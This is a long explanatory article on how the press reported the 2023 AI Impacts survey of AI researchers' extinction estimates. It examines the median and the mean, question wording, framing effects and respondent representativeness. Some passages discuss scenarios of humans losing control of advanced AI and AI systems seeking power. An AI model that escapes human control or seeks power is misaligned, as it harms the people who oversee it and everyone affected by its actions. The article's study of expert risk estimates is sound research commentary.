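# The dispute over headlines that scientists put a 5% chance on human extinction from AI

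## The survey and the headlines of January 2024

In early January 2024, New Scientist published an article under the headline "There's a 5% chance of AI causing humans to go extinct, say scientists". The 5% was the median answer that AI researchers gave to survey questions about extinction and similarly grave outcomes, and people disagree about whether a headline can fairly present this as a chance of extinction. Some critics also think the survey's wording steered the answers or that the respondents do not represent their field, while others doubt that anyone's guess about such an event is worth reporting as a number.

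The survey was the 2023 edition of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). AI Impacts, a research project in Berkeley, California, led by Katja Grace, has run it four times with largely the same questions. It had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. AI Impacts has also published the results of the fourth edition, run in 2024, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research, gives the fullest account of the 2023 edition.

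### How AI Impacts ran it

The team wanted the views of AI researchers, so it collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at any of six venues. Five are conferences, where most new AI research appears. NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (on machine learning) and ICLR (on learning representations) are the leading ones for machine learning, while AAAI and IJCAI cover a wider range of AI topics. The sixth is the Journal of Machine Learning Research (JMLR). The 2022 edition of the survey had gone only to a random half of the authors at NeurIPS and ICML, so the 2023 list was longer and broader.

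The team found email addresses for 20,066 of the names. Of these, 1,607 bounced or failed, leaving 18,459 working addresses. The team received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%, counting anyone who answered at least one question. Another 492 people opened the questionnaire but answered nothing.

Payment helped get the number that high. The team first drew two random pilot groups of 1,003 addresses each and offered one group $50 for taking part and the other nothing. It invited both groups on 11 October 2023. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so Grace and colleagues extended the $50 to everybody, including the unpaid pilot group, with a charitable donation as an alternative. The main invitations followed on 15 October, and the survey closed on 24 October. The emails described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", to keep people's opinions from affecting whether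 they took part.

Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the project. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, is now called Coefficient Giving, according to Karger and Kuusela (2026), whose research it funded.

Only a small part of the questionnaire was about extinction. Many questions were about when AI would be able to fold laundry, write a bestselling novel or do any of 37 other tasks, and when it would surpass people at everything. Others were about misinformation, inequality and the priority that society should give to safety research. Nobody saw every question, because the software showed most of them to a random fraction of the respondents to keep the survey short (the team estimated a median of 16 minutes). Random assignment also means that the people who see a question should resemble the whole pool of respondents, apart from sampling error. The team can therefore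 give two groups different wordings of one question and attribute a large gap between their answers to the wording.

On average, 96% of the people who were shown an ordinary question answered it. The paper is easy to misread on this point, because a question with 655 answers in a survey of 2,778 people looks like one that three quarters of the respondents refused to answer.

### The four questions that mention extinction

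One question went to every respondent. It depends on the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which the team defined as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were to ignore tasks for which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider what machines could do, whether or not anyone used them for it. A machine that did most paid work better than people, or all of it better but at a higher cost, would not qualify.

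The impact question told respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and asked how good or bad its overall effect on humanity would be "in the long run". They answered by dividing 100% among five outcomes:

- extremely good, with rapid growth in human flourishing as the example
- on balance good
- more or less neutral
- on balance bad
- extremely bad, with human extinction as the example

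Extinction appears only as an example of the last category. A respondent who considered some other calamity extremely bad would have included its probability in that category too.

Near the end of the survey, each respondent got one of three questions that named extinction directly. AI Impacts' results page, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), gives their wording. The general extinction question asked what probability the respondent put on advances in AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The loss-of-control question asked about the same outcome, but only as a result of "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The 100-year question asked about the outcome as a result of AI advances in general, but only within the next 100 years.

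| Question | Cause | Outcome | Time limit | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact question | HLMI, which respondents assume will exist | "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", one of five categories | None | 2,704 |
| General extinction question | Future AI advances | Extinction, or disempowerment as permanent and severe | None | 1,321 |
| Loss-of-control question | Human inability to control advanced AI | Extinction, or disempowerment as permanent and severe | None | 661 |
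| 100-year question | Future AI advances | Extinction, or disempowerment as permanent and severe | 100 years | 655 |

The four counts add up to 5,341, nearly twice the number of participants, because almost everyone is counted twice, once in the first row and once in one of the other three. The last three rows total 2,637 people, or 95% of all respondents. About half of them got the general extinction question, and about a quarter got each of the other two.

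Only the impact question is conditional on HLMI existing. Someone who thinks such machines will never exist could consistently give a high figure there and a low one on the general extinction question. Any extinction within 100 years is also an extinction at some time, so a consistent person should never give the 100-year question a higher probability than the general one. The same should hold for the loss-of-control question, if failing to control AI counts as one way that AI advances could lead to catastrophe. No respondent saw more than one of these three questions, so the results can be used to compare groups but not to check whether any individual was consistent.

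The impact question has been in the survey since 2016. The general and loss-of-control questions were already in the 2022 edition, where only 149 and 162 people answered them, respectively. The 100-year question was new in 2023.

AI Impacts summarises the answers by their median and their mean. The median is the middle answer when all the answers are ranked, so at least half of the respondents gave that figure or higher, and at least half gave that figure or lower. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by their number. If five researchers answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%, the median is 5% and the mean is 13.2%. If the highest answer were 90% instead, the mean would rise to 21.2% and the median would still be 5%. The 5% in the headlines is the median for three of the four questions. The median for the fourth, on loss of control, was 10%.

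### From preprint to journal

The results first appeared as a preprint, a paper posted online before journal review. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) opened their abstract with forecasts about timing, chiefly a 50% chance by 2047 that machines would outperform people at every task. They turned to extinction in the second half, reporting the share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. The abstract does not include the median of 5%. AI Impacts announced the paper on its blog with six findings in pictures, the first of which was also about timing.

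New Scientist put both extinction and the 5% figure in its headline. Its article also carried a comment from Grace, which the Washington Examiner's *AI 'superintelligence' would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024) repeated on 4 January. Grace called it "an important signal" that most AI researchers do not find it strongly implausible that advanced AI destroys humanity, and added that a widespread belief in a "non-minuscule risk" is far more informative than the precise figure. The comment fits awkwardly under a headline that features the exact percentage, though Grace was not complaining about the headline.

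Other outlets had the story within hours. FOX 9, a local American broadcaster, credited New Scientist but included "at least", which the magazine's headline lacked, in *AI brings at least a 5% chance of human extinction* (2024). Semafor's *Researchers think there's a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity* omitted those words, and a short video from The Independent, *Chance that AI could cause humans to go extinct, scientists say*, used New Scientist's headline word for word. Gizmodo reported that the overwhelming feeling among the researchers was uncertainty. By 23 January, IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024) was calling the median an "average estimate", which is loose wording for a survey whose means were well above its medians. TIME (2024) profiled Grace that September in a piece centred on the survey.

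*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, an article in Scientific American, criticized the survey. Three of the researchers it quoted had been on the survey's mailing list. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the association behind the AAAI conference, read the questions but declined to answer because he thought many of them took the existential-risk point of view for granted. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam answered and later regretted it. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, did not respond to the invitation, and criticized the survey's list of venues for leaving out the conferences on AI and ethics.

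Scientific American also reported that AI Impacts had received funds from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds. Both funders support effective altruism, a movement that aims to use resources for the greatest possible benefit to human lives and has come to treat AI as a threat to human existence. Some researchers suggested that this connection had influenced how the survey framed its questions about existential risk. Grace replied that such criticism was "probably hard to head off", that she had written at length on the arguments against AI driving humanity extinct, and that beliefs within AI Impacts varied more than people think.

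She returned to the point later in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. She wrote that funding for this kind of work had been easy to find, so the team had little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money went to paying respondents, which is a way of reducing bias. This is a fair answer to the suspicion that the team skewed its results to suit a sponsor. It is a weaker answer to the milder worry that funders who already fear extinction from AI choose researchers who are inclined to ask about it. That kind of influence would show in the choice and wording of the questions, which outsiders can judge for themselves because AI Impacts has published the full questionnaire and the anonymised answers.

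The Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research, which had also published the 2016 survey, published the paper in October 2025, 21 months after the headlines. The new version covers both the 2022 and 2023 editions, and its abstract gives the preprint's extinction results in rounded form. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

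Grace wrote the FAQ at about the time the journal paper came out, to clear up what she regarded as misunderstandings before the 2024 results appeared. Most of it defends the survey, including against claims that only a handful of respondents were asked the extinction questions or that many dropped out when they reached them. But in a list of the survey's real limitations, she grants that it is unclear how much of the probability respondents meant for literal extinction and how much for severe disempowerment or other extremely bad outcomes. She adds that some evidence suggests the share for extinction is low, and that shortening the result to a "risk of extinction" can mislead if many respondents had something else in mind.

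## What the 5% figure counts

The 5% is only the median answer, whatever outcome the respondents had in mind. Grace and colleagues also reported the mean and the share of respondents who gave at least 10%, and both look rather different from the number in the headlines.

| Question | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact question ("extremely bad" outcome) | 5% | 9% | 38% |
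| General extinction question | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Loss-of-control question | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| 100-year question | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Suppose five researchers answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 60%. The median is 5% and the mean is 17.2%. Two of the five gave at least 10%, and three gave at least 5%, so a reporter could truthfully write that more than half of them put the chance at 5% or higher. But "researchers say there is a 5% chance" is true of only one of them. Two of the others gave 1% or less, and the remaining two gave 20% or more.

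The real answers were similarly spread out. On the impact question, 57.8% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and 37.8% gave it at least 10%. The headline figure is therefore about right for the 20% who gave at least 5% but less than 10%. About 42% gave a lower number, and 38% gave one at least twice as high.

Grace and colleagues reported in their preprint that the interquartile range for the general extinction question, the width of the band that holds the middle half of the answers, was 19 percentage points. Since the median was 5% and most people answered in round numbers, the band probably ran from 1% to 20%. If so, about a quarter of respondents gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 20% or more.

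"Half of AI researchers put the risk between 1% and 20%" would have been a duller headline than New Scientist's, but more informative. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) recommended showing this kind of range. AI Impacts published this reanalysis of the survey's forecasts of when AI will reach various milestones. Earlier charts of those forecasts did not show how much experts disagreed. Adamczewski made four changes and expressed more confidence in this one than in the other three.

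### Median or mean

The 5% in the headlines is a median. The usual alternative, the mean, was between 9% and 19%, depending on the question. Reporters who used the median therefore chose the less alarming number.

The argument for the median is that very high answers pull up the mean, and for the general extinction question we can estimate roughly how far. If the middle half of the answers ran from 1% to 20%, the lower three quarters of respondents contributed at most 6.5 points to the mean of 16.2%. The most worried quarter must have contributed at least 9.7 points, so their average answer was at least 39%. The mean therefore mostly reflects how worried that quarter is, which is a serious weakness if some of them answered carelessly or to make a point.

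But they may have meant what they wrote, and the mean counts every respondent's probability equally. Someone who thinks each researcher is equally likely to be right should take the mean as their own probability. The median reflects whether an answer was above the middle, but not whether it was 10% or 90%.

The five means on the impact question must add up to 100%, because every respondent's answers did, but the medians need not. Among respondents working in academia, the medians were 10% for extremely good, 25% for good, 20% for neutral, 15% for bad and 5% for extremely bad. These add up to only 75%, so they can't together be one person's forecast.

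Grace and colleagues themselves use the mean for the timing of AI milestones. They fit a curve of rising probability over time to each person's answers, then average the curves. The forecast of a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 is therefore an average of everyone's views, while the 5% in the headlines is the middle respondent's answer. Grace and colleagues disclose both the median and the mean for the extinction questions, but anyone who compares the two findings is comparing different kinds of summary. Adamczewski switched the timing forecasts to the median, mainly for mathematical convenience, and had "very low" confidence that this was an improvement.

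Adamczewski also discusses the geometric mean of odds, a method that some forecasting researchers prefer. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a probability of 20% becomes odds of 0.25. The method multiplies the odds of all *n* people together, takes the *n*th root and converts the result back into a probability. Very small answers can therefore change the result a great deal. For the five researchers above, the result is zero because one of them answered 0%. If that person had answered 0.1%, the result would be 4.4%, and with 0.001% it would be 1.8%. The median would be 5% and the mean 17.2% in all three cases.

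Whether this sensitivity is good depends on whether people who give tiny probabilities have good reasons for them. Adamczewski thinks the method is advisable only for someone willing to take extreme predictions at face value, and warns that such predictions may be overconfident. The method also failed on the timing data, where many of the fitted probabilities were practically 0 or 1. The extinction answers would cause the same problem, since some respondents entered 0%.

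Grace writes in the AI Impacts FAQ that she would not be surprised if many of the answers of 0% and 1% stood for tiny fractions of a percent, but that this is irrelevant to the median and nearly irrelevant to the mean. She is right about the arithmetic. Still, a sceptic who thinks the chance is one in a million disagrees profoundly with a colleague who thinks it is one in a hundred, and the difference would not show up in either published summary.

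The median seems better for describing a typical researcher, and the mean for describing how much probability the group as a whole assigns to extinction. A report could instead give the share of researchers whose estimates exceed some threshold, but someone would have to choose the threshold.

### Why the median hardly moves

On the impact question, the median for an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Between 2022 and 2023, however, the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. With 559 answers in 2022 and 2,704 in 2023, that ten-point drop is too large to put down to chance. The broader mailing list of 2023 is not an obvious explanation either, because Grace and colleagues found that authors from the two original conferences held very similar opinions to the full sample.

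The median did not change because people like round numbers. Someone who thinks the chance is small but real tends to write 5% or 10%, and seldom 6% or 7%. The survey shows several signs of this habit. Grace and colleagues list the median for each of the five outcomes in seven overlapping groups of respondents, such as those in industry or those who studied in Asia. Of these 35 medians, 32 are multiples of five, and the median for an extremely bad outcome is 5% in every group. The general extinction question had the same median and interquartile range in 2022 and 2023, although nearly nine times as many people answered it the second time. The same was true of the loss-of-control question.

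When a fifth of respondents give 5% or slightly more, many people can change their minds without shifting the median. It stays in that range as long as more than half give at least 5% and fewer than half give at least 10%. In 2022, 48% gave at least 10%. If three more respondents in every hundred had answered 10% instead of 5%, the median would have doubled, and the press might have reported that the risk had doubled.

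A few different answers could have lowered the median for the loss-of-control question. That median was 10%, twice that of the general extinction question, but only 340 of the 661 respondents (51.4%) answered 10% or more. If ten of those 340 had chosen a number below 10%, the median would have been below 10% too. The share of respondents who answered 10% or more differs by only about four percentage points between the two questions, and the mean differs by about three.

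These results don't prove that researchers became less worried between 2022 and 2023. The mean for the general extinction question rose from 15.7% to 16.2%, and the mean for loss of control fell from 20.5% to 19.4%. Only about 150 people answered each of these questions in 2022, so a change of less than about four points could easily be sampling error. The only evidence of declining worry comes from the impact question, where the mean probability of extremely good outcomes also fell as respondents moved towards the middle of the scale.

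The median for an extremely bad outcome also differed from 5% in a 2019 survey outside the AI Impacts series. Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before about the same five outcomes, and the median was 2%, according to Grace and colleagues. Because answers cluster at a few numbers, a fairly modest difference in opinion could explain the gap between 2% and 5%. A similar difference could explain the most striking change in the AI Impacts medians, a fall from 20% to 10% for extremely good outcomes between 2016 and 2022.

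### How the news reports compare

New Scientist correctly referred to the 58% of researchers who gave 5% or more on the impact question, but it left out "at least". Readers would have thought that a majority of researchers had answered 5%, when about two thirds of that majority had given 10% or more.

Grace also uses "at least" in a second sense. In the AI Impacts FAQ, she argues that a median of 5% within 100 years implies a median of 5% or more over all time. But respondents asked the question without a time limit also had a median of 5%, so her argument supports "at least 5%" as cautious wording, not a higher figure.

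The mean answer to the general extinction question was 16.2%, not the 5% that IT Brew reported as the "average estimate". When the reporter asked Grace whether 5% was good or bad news, Grace called it "totally bad news".

Gizmodo attached the 5% figure to the wrong question in *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*. Its first sentence gives 5% as the scientists' estimate of the chance that AI will become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity. That is closest to the loss-of-control question, where the median was 10%. Gizmodo also wrote that roughly half of the optimists gave extinction a "non-zero" possibility. About half of them gave at least 5% to extremely bad outcomes, so the share who gave more than zero must have been at least as large. Both errors make the researchers look less worried than they were.

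The Independent told viewers that 48% of participants saw a 5% chance of extinction or other extremely bad outcomes. In fact, 58% saw at least a 5% chance. The 48% applies only to the optimists, the 68% of respondents who thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones. Optimists who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance make up about a third of all respondents. Among respondents who weren't optimists, the share who did so works out at nearly four in five.

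The Independent and Gizmodo both reported that 68% of respondents leaned towards good outcomes, a finding that does not fit in a headline about extinction. It is an important part of the result and is consistent with the rest, since 64% of all respondents gave some probability to both the extremely good and the extremely bad outcome. Among the pessimists, 59% put at least 5% on the extremely good outcome. The median for extremely good outcomes was 10%, so by New Scientist's method it would have been equally fair to run a headline saying that scientists see a 10% chance of AI making humanity flourish.

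Although its article was the most hostile to the survey, Scientific American reported the number most accurately, writing that half of the respondents had predicted a probability of 5% or more.

The survey team was careless about a similar point. In the paper's section on extinction, Grace and colleagues write that between 41% and 51% of respondents estimated a "greater than 10%" chance. Their abstract has "at least a 10% chance", and the chart in their appendix has "10% or higher". Only "at least 10%" can be right, because the 51% comes from the loss-of-control question, which had a median of 10%, and no more than half of the answers can be above the median. The error is in both the preprint and the journal version.

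AI Impacts made the same mistake again when it announced the results on social media on 4 January 2024, writing that about a third to a half of respondents "give over 10%". DailyAI embedded that post below its own summary, which correctly gave the figure as "at least a 10% chance". The distinction matters because 10% is such a popular answer that the share of researchers who went above it may be a good deal smaller than the published figures.

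## What the questions asked and how wording moved the answers

New Scientist's headline was about human extinction, but none of the survey's four questions was about extinction alone. Critics also complain that the questions assumed high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be developed or left out how a catastrophe would happen. An experiment on college graduates suggests that a different answer format might have produced a far lower estimate.

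### Extinction or disempowerment

In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace explains that the team added disempowerment to include scenarios that are effectively the end of humanity even if some people survive. She concedes that this leaves her uncertain how much of the 5% stands for literal extinction. She suspects the share is low because some respondents mentioned other risks in their written comments and because AI researchers, in her experience, often worry more about other things. This evidence is weak, because someone may worry more about misinformation only because it is more likely, and still have extinction in mind when answering a question about extinction.

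If respondents were consistent, they would not have given extinction alone a higher probability than extinction or disempowerment, so the median for extinction alone on the general question could have been at most 5%. Grace's "at least 5%" is defensible only for the two outcomes together.

The wording also leaves respondents to decide what counts as severe disempowerment. Grace and colleagues report that, elsewhere in the survey, 47% considered it an important concern that near-full automation might leave most people economically powerless. A respondent who expected that condition to be permanent could reasonably have counted it, though few readers of a headline about extinction would picture mass unemployment.

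Grace and colleagues write that the similar answers to the direct questions and the impact question "might suggest" that most of the extremely bad outcomes respondents imagined were extinction or similar disempowerment. But only the medians are close, and they would be close anyway because respondents tend to choose 5% or 10%. The means are 9% for the impact question and between 14% and 19% for the direct questions. Even if the answers matched exactly, they would not show how the probability divides between people dying out and people losing power.

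A separate question about extinction would have helped, because estimates can change a lot when a question asks only about extinction. In a 2022 tournament described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 but a 6% chance of human extinction.

### Assuming that HLMI will exist

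Dietterich objected in Scientific American that some questions told respondents to assume HLMI would eventually exist, which not every AI researcher believes. He thought almost any result from such questions could support alarming conclusions.

He is right about the impact question, but the other three questions do not include the assumption. They mention only "future AI advances" or "future advanced AI systems", yet their medians were still 5% or 10%, and their means were higher than the impact question's. If the assumption had inflated the answers, answers to the questions without it should have been lower.

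The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of assuming that HLMI will exist, because the direct questions also differ in format and in the outcome they describe. Respondents reached them near the end of the survey, after imagining a world with HLMI for the impact question. Dropping the assumption would lower a researcher's answer, but not necessarily to near zero. A researcher who gives extremely bad outcomes a 5% chance if HLMI exists, thinks there is a 50% chance that it ever will, and sees no danger in weaker systems should give an overall probability of 2.5%. The answer would be close to zero only if the researcher thought HLMI very unlikely, and the respondents as a group expected it to be feasible by the middle of the century.

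The survey could have produced results that didn't support alarm, because respondents were free to put 0% on the "extremely bad" category and their probability on the "extremely good" one instead.

Dietterich also thinks that asking about extinction at all promotes the idea that AI threatens our existence. Half of the respondents got questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey first mentioned extinction. That may have made extinction less prominent in their minds, but they too had to estimate its probability.

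### Naming a cause raised the answers

Van Erven complained that the survey encouraged "baseless speculation" about extinction without specifying a mechanism. He also found it unclear what the hypothetical AI could do and when it would exist. One question does name a cause, human inability to control advanced AI, though it is a broad one. That question can therefore be used to test how respondents handled a more specific scenario.

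Extinction through loss of control of AI is one form of extinction through AI. The general question also covers other forms, such as people using AI they fully control to build a weapon that kills everyone. The loss-of-control question should therefore have received lower answers, but its median was 10%, compared with 5% for the general question, and its mean was 19.4%, compared with 16.2%.

Different people answered the two questions, so chance could explain some of the 3.2-point gap between the mean answers. Based on the spread of answers in the preprint and the sizes of the two groups, the gap has a standard error (how much it would typically vary from one random sample to another) of about 1.2 points. The gap is about 2.7 times its standard error, and chance alone would produce one that large less than once in a hundred times. The 2022 survey had the same pattern, though its groups were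 too small to be convincing by themselves.

Psychologists call this kind of mistake the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed story to be more likely than a vaguer one that includes it. A machine escaping human control is easier to picture than "AI advances" causing extinction. Some respondents may instead have misread the question as asking how likely extinction would be *if* humans could not control AI. Either way, the more specific question drew higher estimates, although the outcome it described could not logically be more likely. Supplying the mechanism that van Erven found lacking might therefore well have made the results more alarming.

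Adding a 100-year limit to the question lowered the mean answer, as it should, but only slightly, from 16.2% to 14.4%. Respondents may have expected most of the danger within a century, or they may have paid little attention to the limit.

The largest discrepancy is between the impact question and the general extinction question. Respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes a mean probability of 9% on the impact question, a little over half the mean for the general question. Unless they thought weaker AI was more dangerous, they should have given higher numbers on the impact question, because it assumes HLMI exists and "extremely bad" is at least as broad a category as extinction or similar disempowerment.

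The format is a likely reason. On the impact question, respondents divided 100% among five outcomes, so any probability they gave to disaster had to come from the other four. The general extinction question had a single box and listed no alternatives. People who are unsure also tend to start from an even split among the options, which is 20% with five outcomes but 50% when something either happens or doesn't. That would inflate the single-box answers in particular.

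It is hard to say which format is better. Making respondents consider the alternatives seems useful, but the five categories of outcome are arbitrary, and different ones could have produced a different number. Anyone could use the published answers to check how often the same person gave extinction a higher probability than all extremely bad outcomes combined.

### The experiment with rare events

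These differences are at most about twofold. Ezra Karger and colleagues found a much larger one when they surveyed college graduates about the same risks for the 2023 report on the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament. Asked for a percentage, the graduates gave a median of 5% for human extinction from any cause by 2100. The researchers also tried a version that first listed the odds of some familiar events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". With that version, the median fell to 1 in 15 million, and the median for extinction caused by AI was 1 in 30 million.

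A chance of 1 in 15 million is 750,000 times smaller than 5%. If AI researchers had reacted the same way, the headline would have been about a risk smaller than that of being killed by lightning.

The experiment changed both the examples and the format, and readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement disagreed about which mattered. One thought that "1 in X" by itself makes people think of lotteries and other remote chances, while percentages make them think of elections. Another blamed the string of very unlikely examples. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, was surprised by the size of the effect but expected it to be smaller among experts, who mostly had views on the subject already. A reader replied that a much smaller effect could still be enormous, since experts' estimates might fall by four orders of magnitude instead of six.

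Grace gives several reasons in the AI Impacts FAQ for doubting that this explains the survey's 5%. Someone who thinks the chance is 0.0001% but feels obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents gave 10% or more, which would be a strange way to report a tiny estimate. She knows of only one study that has found the effect. She adds that even if the effect is real, the lower answers are not necessarily more reliable.

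Her first two points are good arguments against the idea that respondents were rounding up a tiny number. But the college graduates probably had no number in mind until somebody asked for one, and the question's format then helped to create it. The same could be true of an AI researcher who has seldom thought about extinction. Her last point is stronger. A list of rare events can lower an estimate just as artificially as a percentage scale can keep it high, and the experiment doesn't show which answer people would stand by after reflection.

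Grace also argues that if thinking about rare events permanently lowered people's estimates, researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines should give lower estimates than the rest. But their median on the extinction questions was 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought about the subject little or very little, according to Grace and colleagues. They acknowledge that the causation may run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to think about the subject.

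A table in the paper almost certainly contains a mistake, so its figures are best ignored here, though they seem to support this argument strongly. It gives the share of people who put more than 10% on an extremely bad outcome as 71% among those who had thought a lot about the subject and 34% among those who had thought little. Those two groups would then contain about 1,000 such people. But only about 1,020 respondents in the whole survey gave 10% or more, which would leave about 20 among the roughly 900 who had thought about it a moderate amount.

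Repeating the experiment on AI researchers would be the obvious way to settle this. Until then, the existing result gives serious reason to distrust the exact figure, but much less reason to believe that the researchers really meant one in a million.

### How much the guesses are worth

The survey's forecasts about timing were also very sensitive to wording. Respondents who were asked about HLMI, which is defined in terms of *tasks*, gave it a 50% chance by 2047. Others were asked when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, and they gave that a 50% chance by 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, but they are about 70 years apart. The gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

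Grace and colleagues do not know why people gave later dates for the occupation question than for the HLMI question. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People who got the occupation question had first considered particular jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, and named one they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking of a job that is hard to automate may have led them to give later dates. A smaller change in wording also affected the answers. The forecast for a 50% chance of HLMI was 17 years when the team supplied the probabilities and asked for the number of years, but 34 years when it supplied the years and asked for probabilities.

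A question's wording affects everyone who reads it, so any error it causes does not shrink as more people answer. Grace and colleagues mention the usual defence of such surveys, that individual errors cancel out in a large group, but this is true only of errors that are independent of one another. They accept that large framing effects make even the aggregate answers a doubtful guide.

Émile Torres of Case Western Reserve University said in New Scientist's article, part of which the website OODA Loop reposted, that surveys of AI experts "don't have a good track record". The article also cited a 2012 study as showing that experts' predictions about AI had been no more accurate in the long run than non-expert public opinion.

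The article as reposted does not name the study, but it is almost certainly Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). Armstrong and Sotala analysed 95 published predictions of when AI would match human abilities, rather than polling the public, and concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts.

Grace (2016) pointed out in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, more than seven years before the headlines, that this conclusion came from a spreadsheet error. The spreadsheet had a column for how each person had arrived at the prediction but none for whether the person was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently mistaken the label "expert authority" for a record of expertise, so they counted several people, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, as both experts and non-experts. They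 agreed that they had made a mistake, and when Armstrong sorted the predictions again by type of person, the groups did differ. Half of the predictions from people who were neither AI researchers nor futurists were for more than 75 years ahead, compared with 23% of those from AI researchers and 8% of those from people working specifically on human-level AI.

The correction removes the evidence that experts predict no better than anyone else, but it doesn't show that they predict well. Torres's general point still stands, because Armstrong and Sotala also found that experts contradicted each other considerably. *Accuracy of AI Predictions*, published by Grace's own organisation, AI Impacts, also rates predictions about AI as less reliable than many other kinds, "though still potentially fairly informative".

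Dietterich doubted that most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis, and said he would prefer to fund research that assesses each risk and benefit. Scientific American noted that nobody had asked respondents to justify their predictions. Dietterich's doubt seems reasonable, since they spent around a quarter of an hour on a survey whose topics ranged from laundry to human extinction. Grace largely agrees. In the FAQ she calls the answers rough estimates and writes that the better response is often urgent, more dedicated analysis rather than action based on the exact numbers.

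She defends collecting them on two grounds. First, people have often claimed that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction, which would be very reassuring if true, but the survey refutes it. Second, governments must rely on some guess about the future whenever they decide to rush or regulate a technology, and she would rather they used the guesses of many informed people than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge.

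The first argument is better because it needs only a good number of researchers to be sincerely concerned, not the 5% to be accurate. A twofold wording effect can't account for their concern. An effect like the one Karger and colleagues found could, in principle, but the survey also has evidence of concern that doesn't involve probabilities. Some respondents read a summary of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that advanced AI may give you "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Of these, 54% called this a very important problem or among the most important in the field. On the other hand, 55% of those asked a different question thought that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

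### A forecast that was too slow

Some of the respondents' forecasts can now be compared with what has happened. One milestone was for AI to solve one of a list of long-standing unsolved mathematics problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, "without more input from humans". Respondents forecast a 50% chance of this within 27 years.

Three years later, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem. He produced it with Anthropic's model Claude, as Faisal (2026) reported in *Mathematicians Certify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof*. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof was correct, after several independent programs had checked it. The proof does not strictly meet the milestone, which allowed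 no further human input, because Alpöge guided the work, but the 27-year forecast still looks far too long.

One milestone is too little evidence to judge how accurate the forecasts are. The 2023 respondents also gave later dates than the 2016 respondents for 15 of the 18 tasks in both surveys, so they did not think the earlier forecasts had always been too late.

Researchers who underestimated AI's abilities did not necessarily underestimate the danger. The impact question assumes that HLMI will exist, and the general extinction question has no time limit, so neither answer depends directly on when HLMI arrives. The timing could matter indirectly, since faster progress leaves less time to learn how to control these systems, though it could also bring better tools for controlling them. The risk also depends on things that a mathematical proof reveals little about, such as whether advanced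 AI will try to gain power. Respondents rated power-seeking the least likely of eleven traits that AI systems might have by 2043, and their estimates may have been too low or too high.

In the survey's results, earlier forecasts for HLMI did not consistently go with higher estimates of risk. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI about 11 years sooner than the others, and their median on the extinction questions was 10%, compared with 5% for those who had studied in Europe or North America. But between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, while the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell.

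## Who answered and whether they represent the field

Of the 18,459 researchers invited, 15% took part. Critics have complained that few participants saw the questions about extinction, that many skipped questions or quit partway, and that participants were not typical AI researchers. It is easy to check the first two complaints against the published numbers, but much harder to tell whether participants were typical, because nobody knows how the other 85% would have answered.

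### The dispute over the 2022 figures

The complaint that few people saw the questions began with the 2022 edition. By spring 2023, Tristan Harris, a critic of the technology industry, was telling audiences that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance that humans would go extinct because they couldn't control AI. The physicist Max Tegmark made a similar claim in TIME. Sundin (2023), in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, objected that only 4% of the people contacted had answered the question behind the claim. The survey team had contacted 4,271 people, of whom 738 responded and 162 answered this question. Half of those 162 gave a chance of 10% or more.

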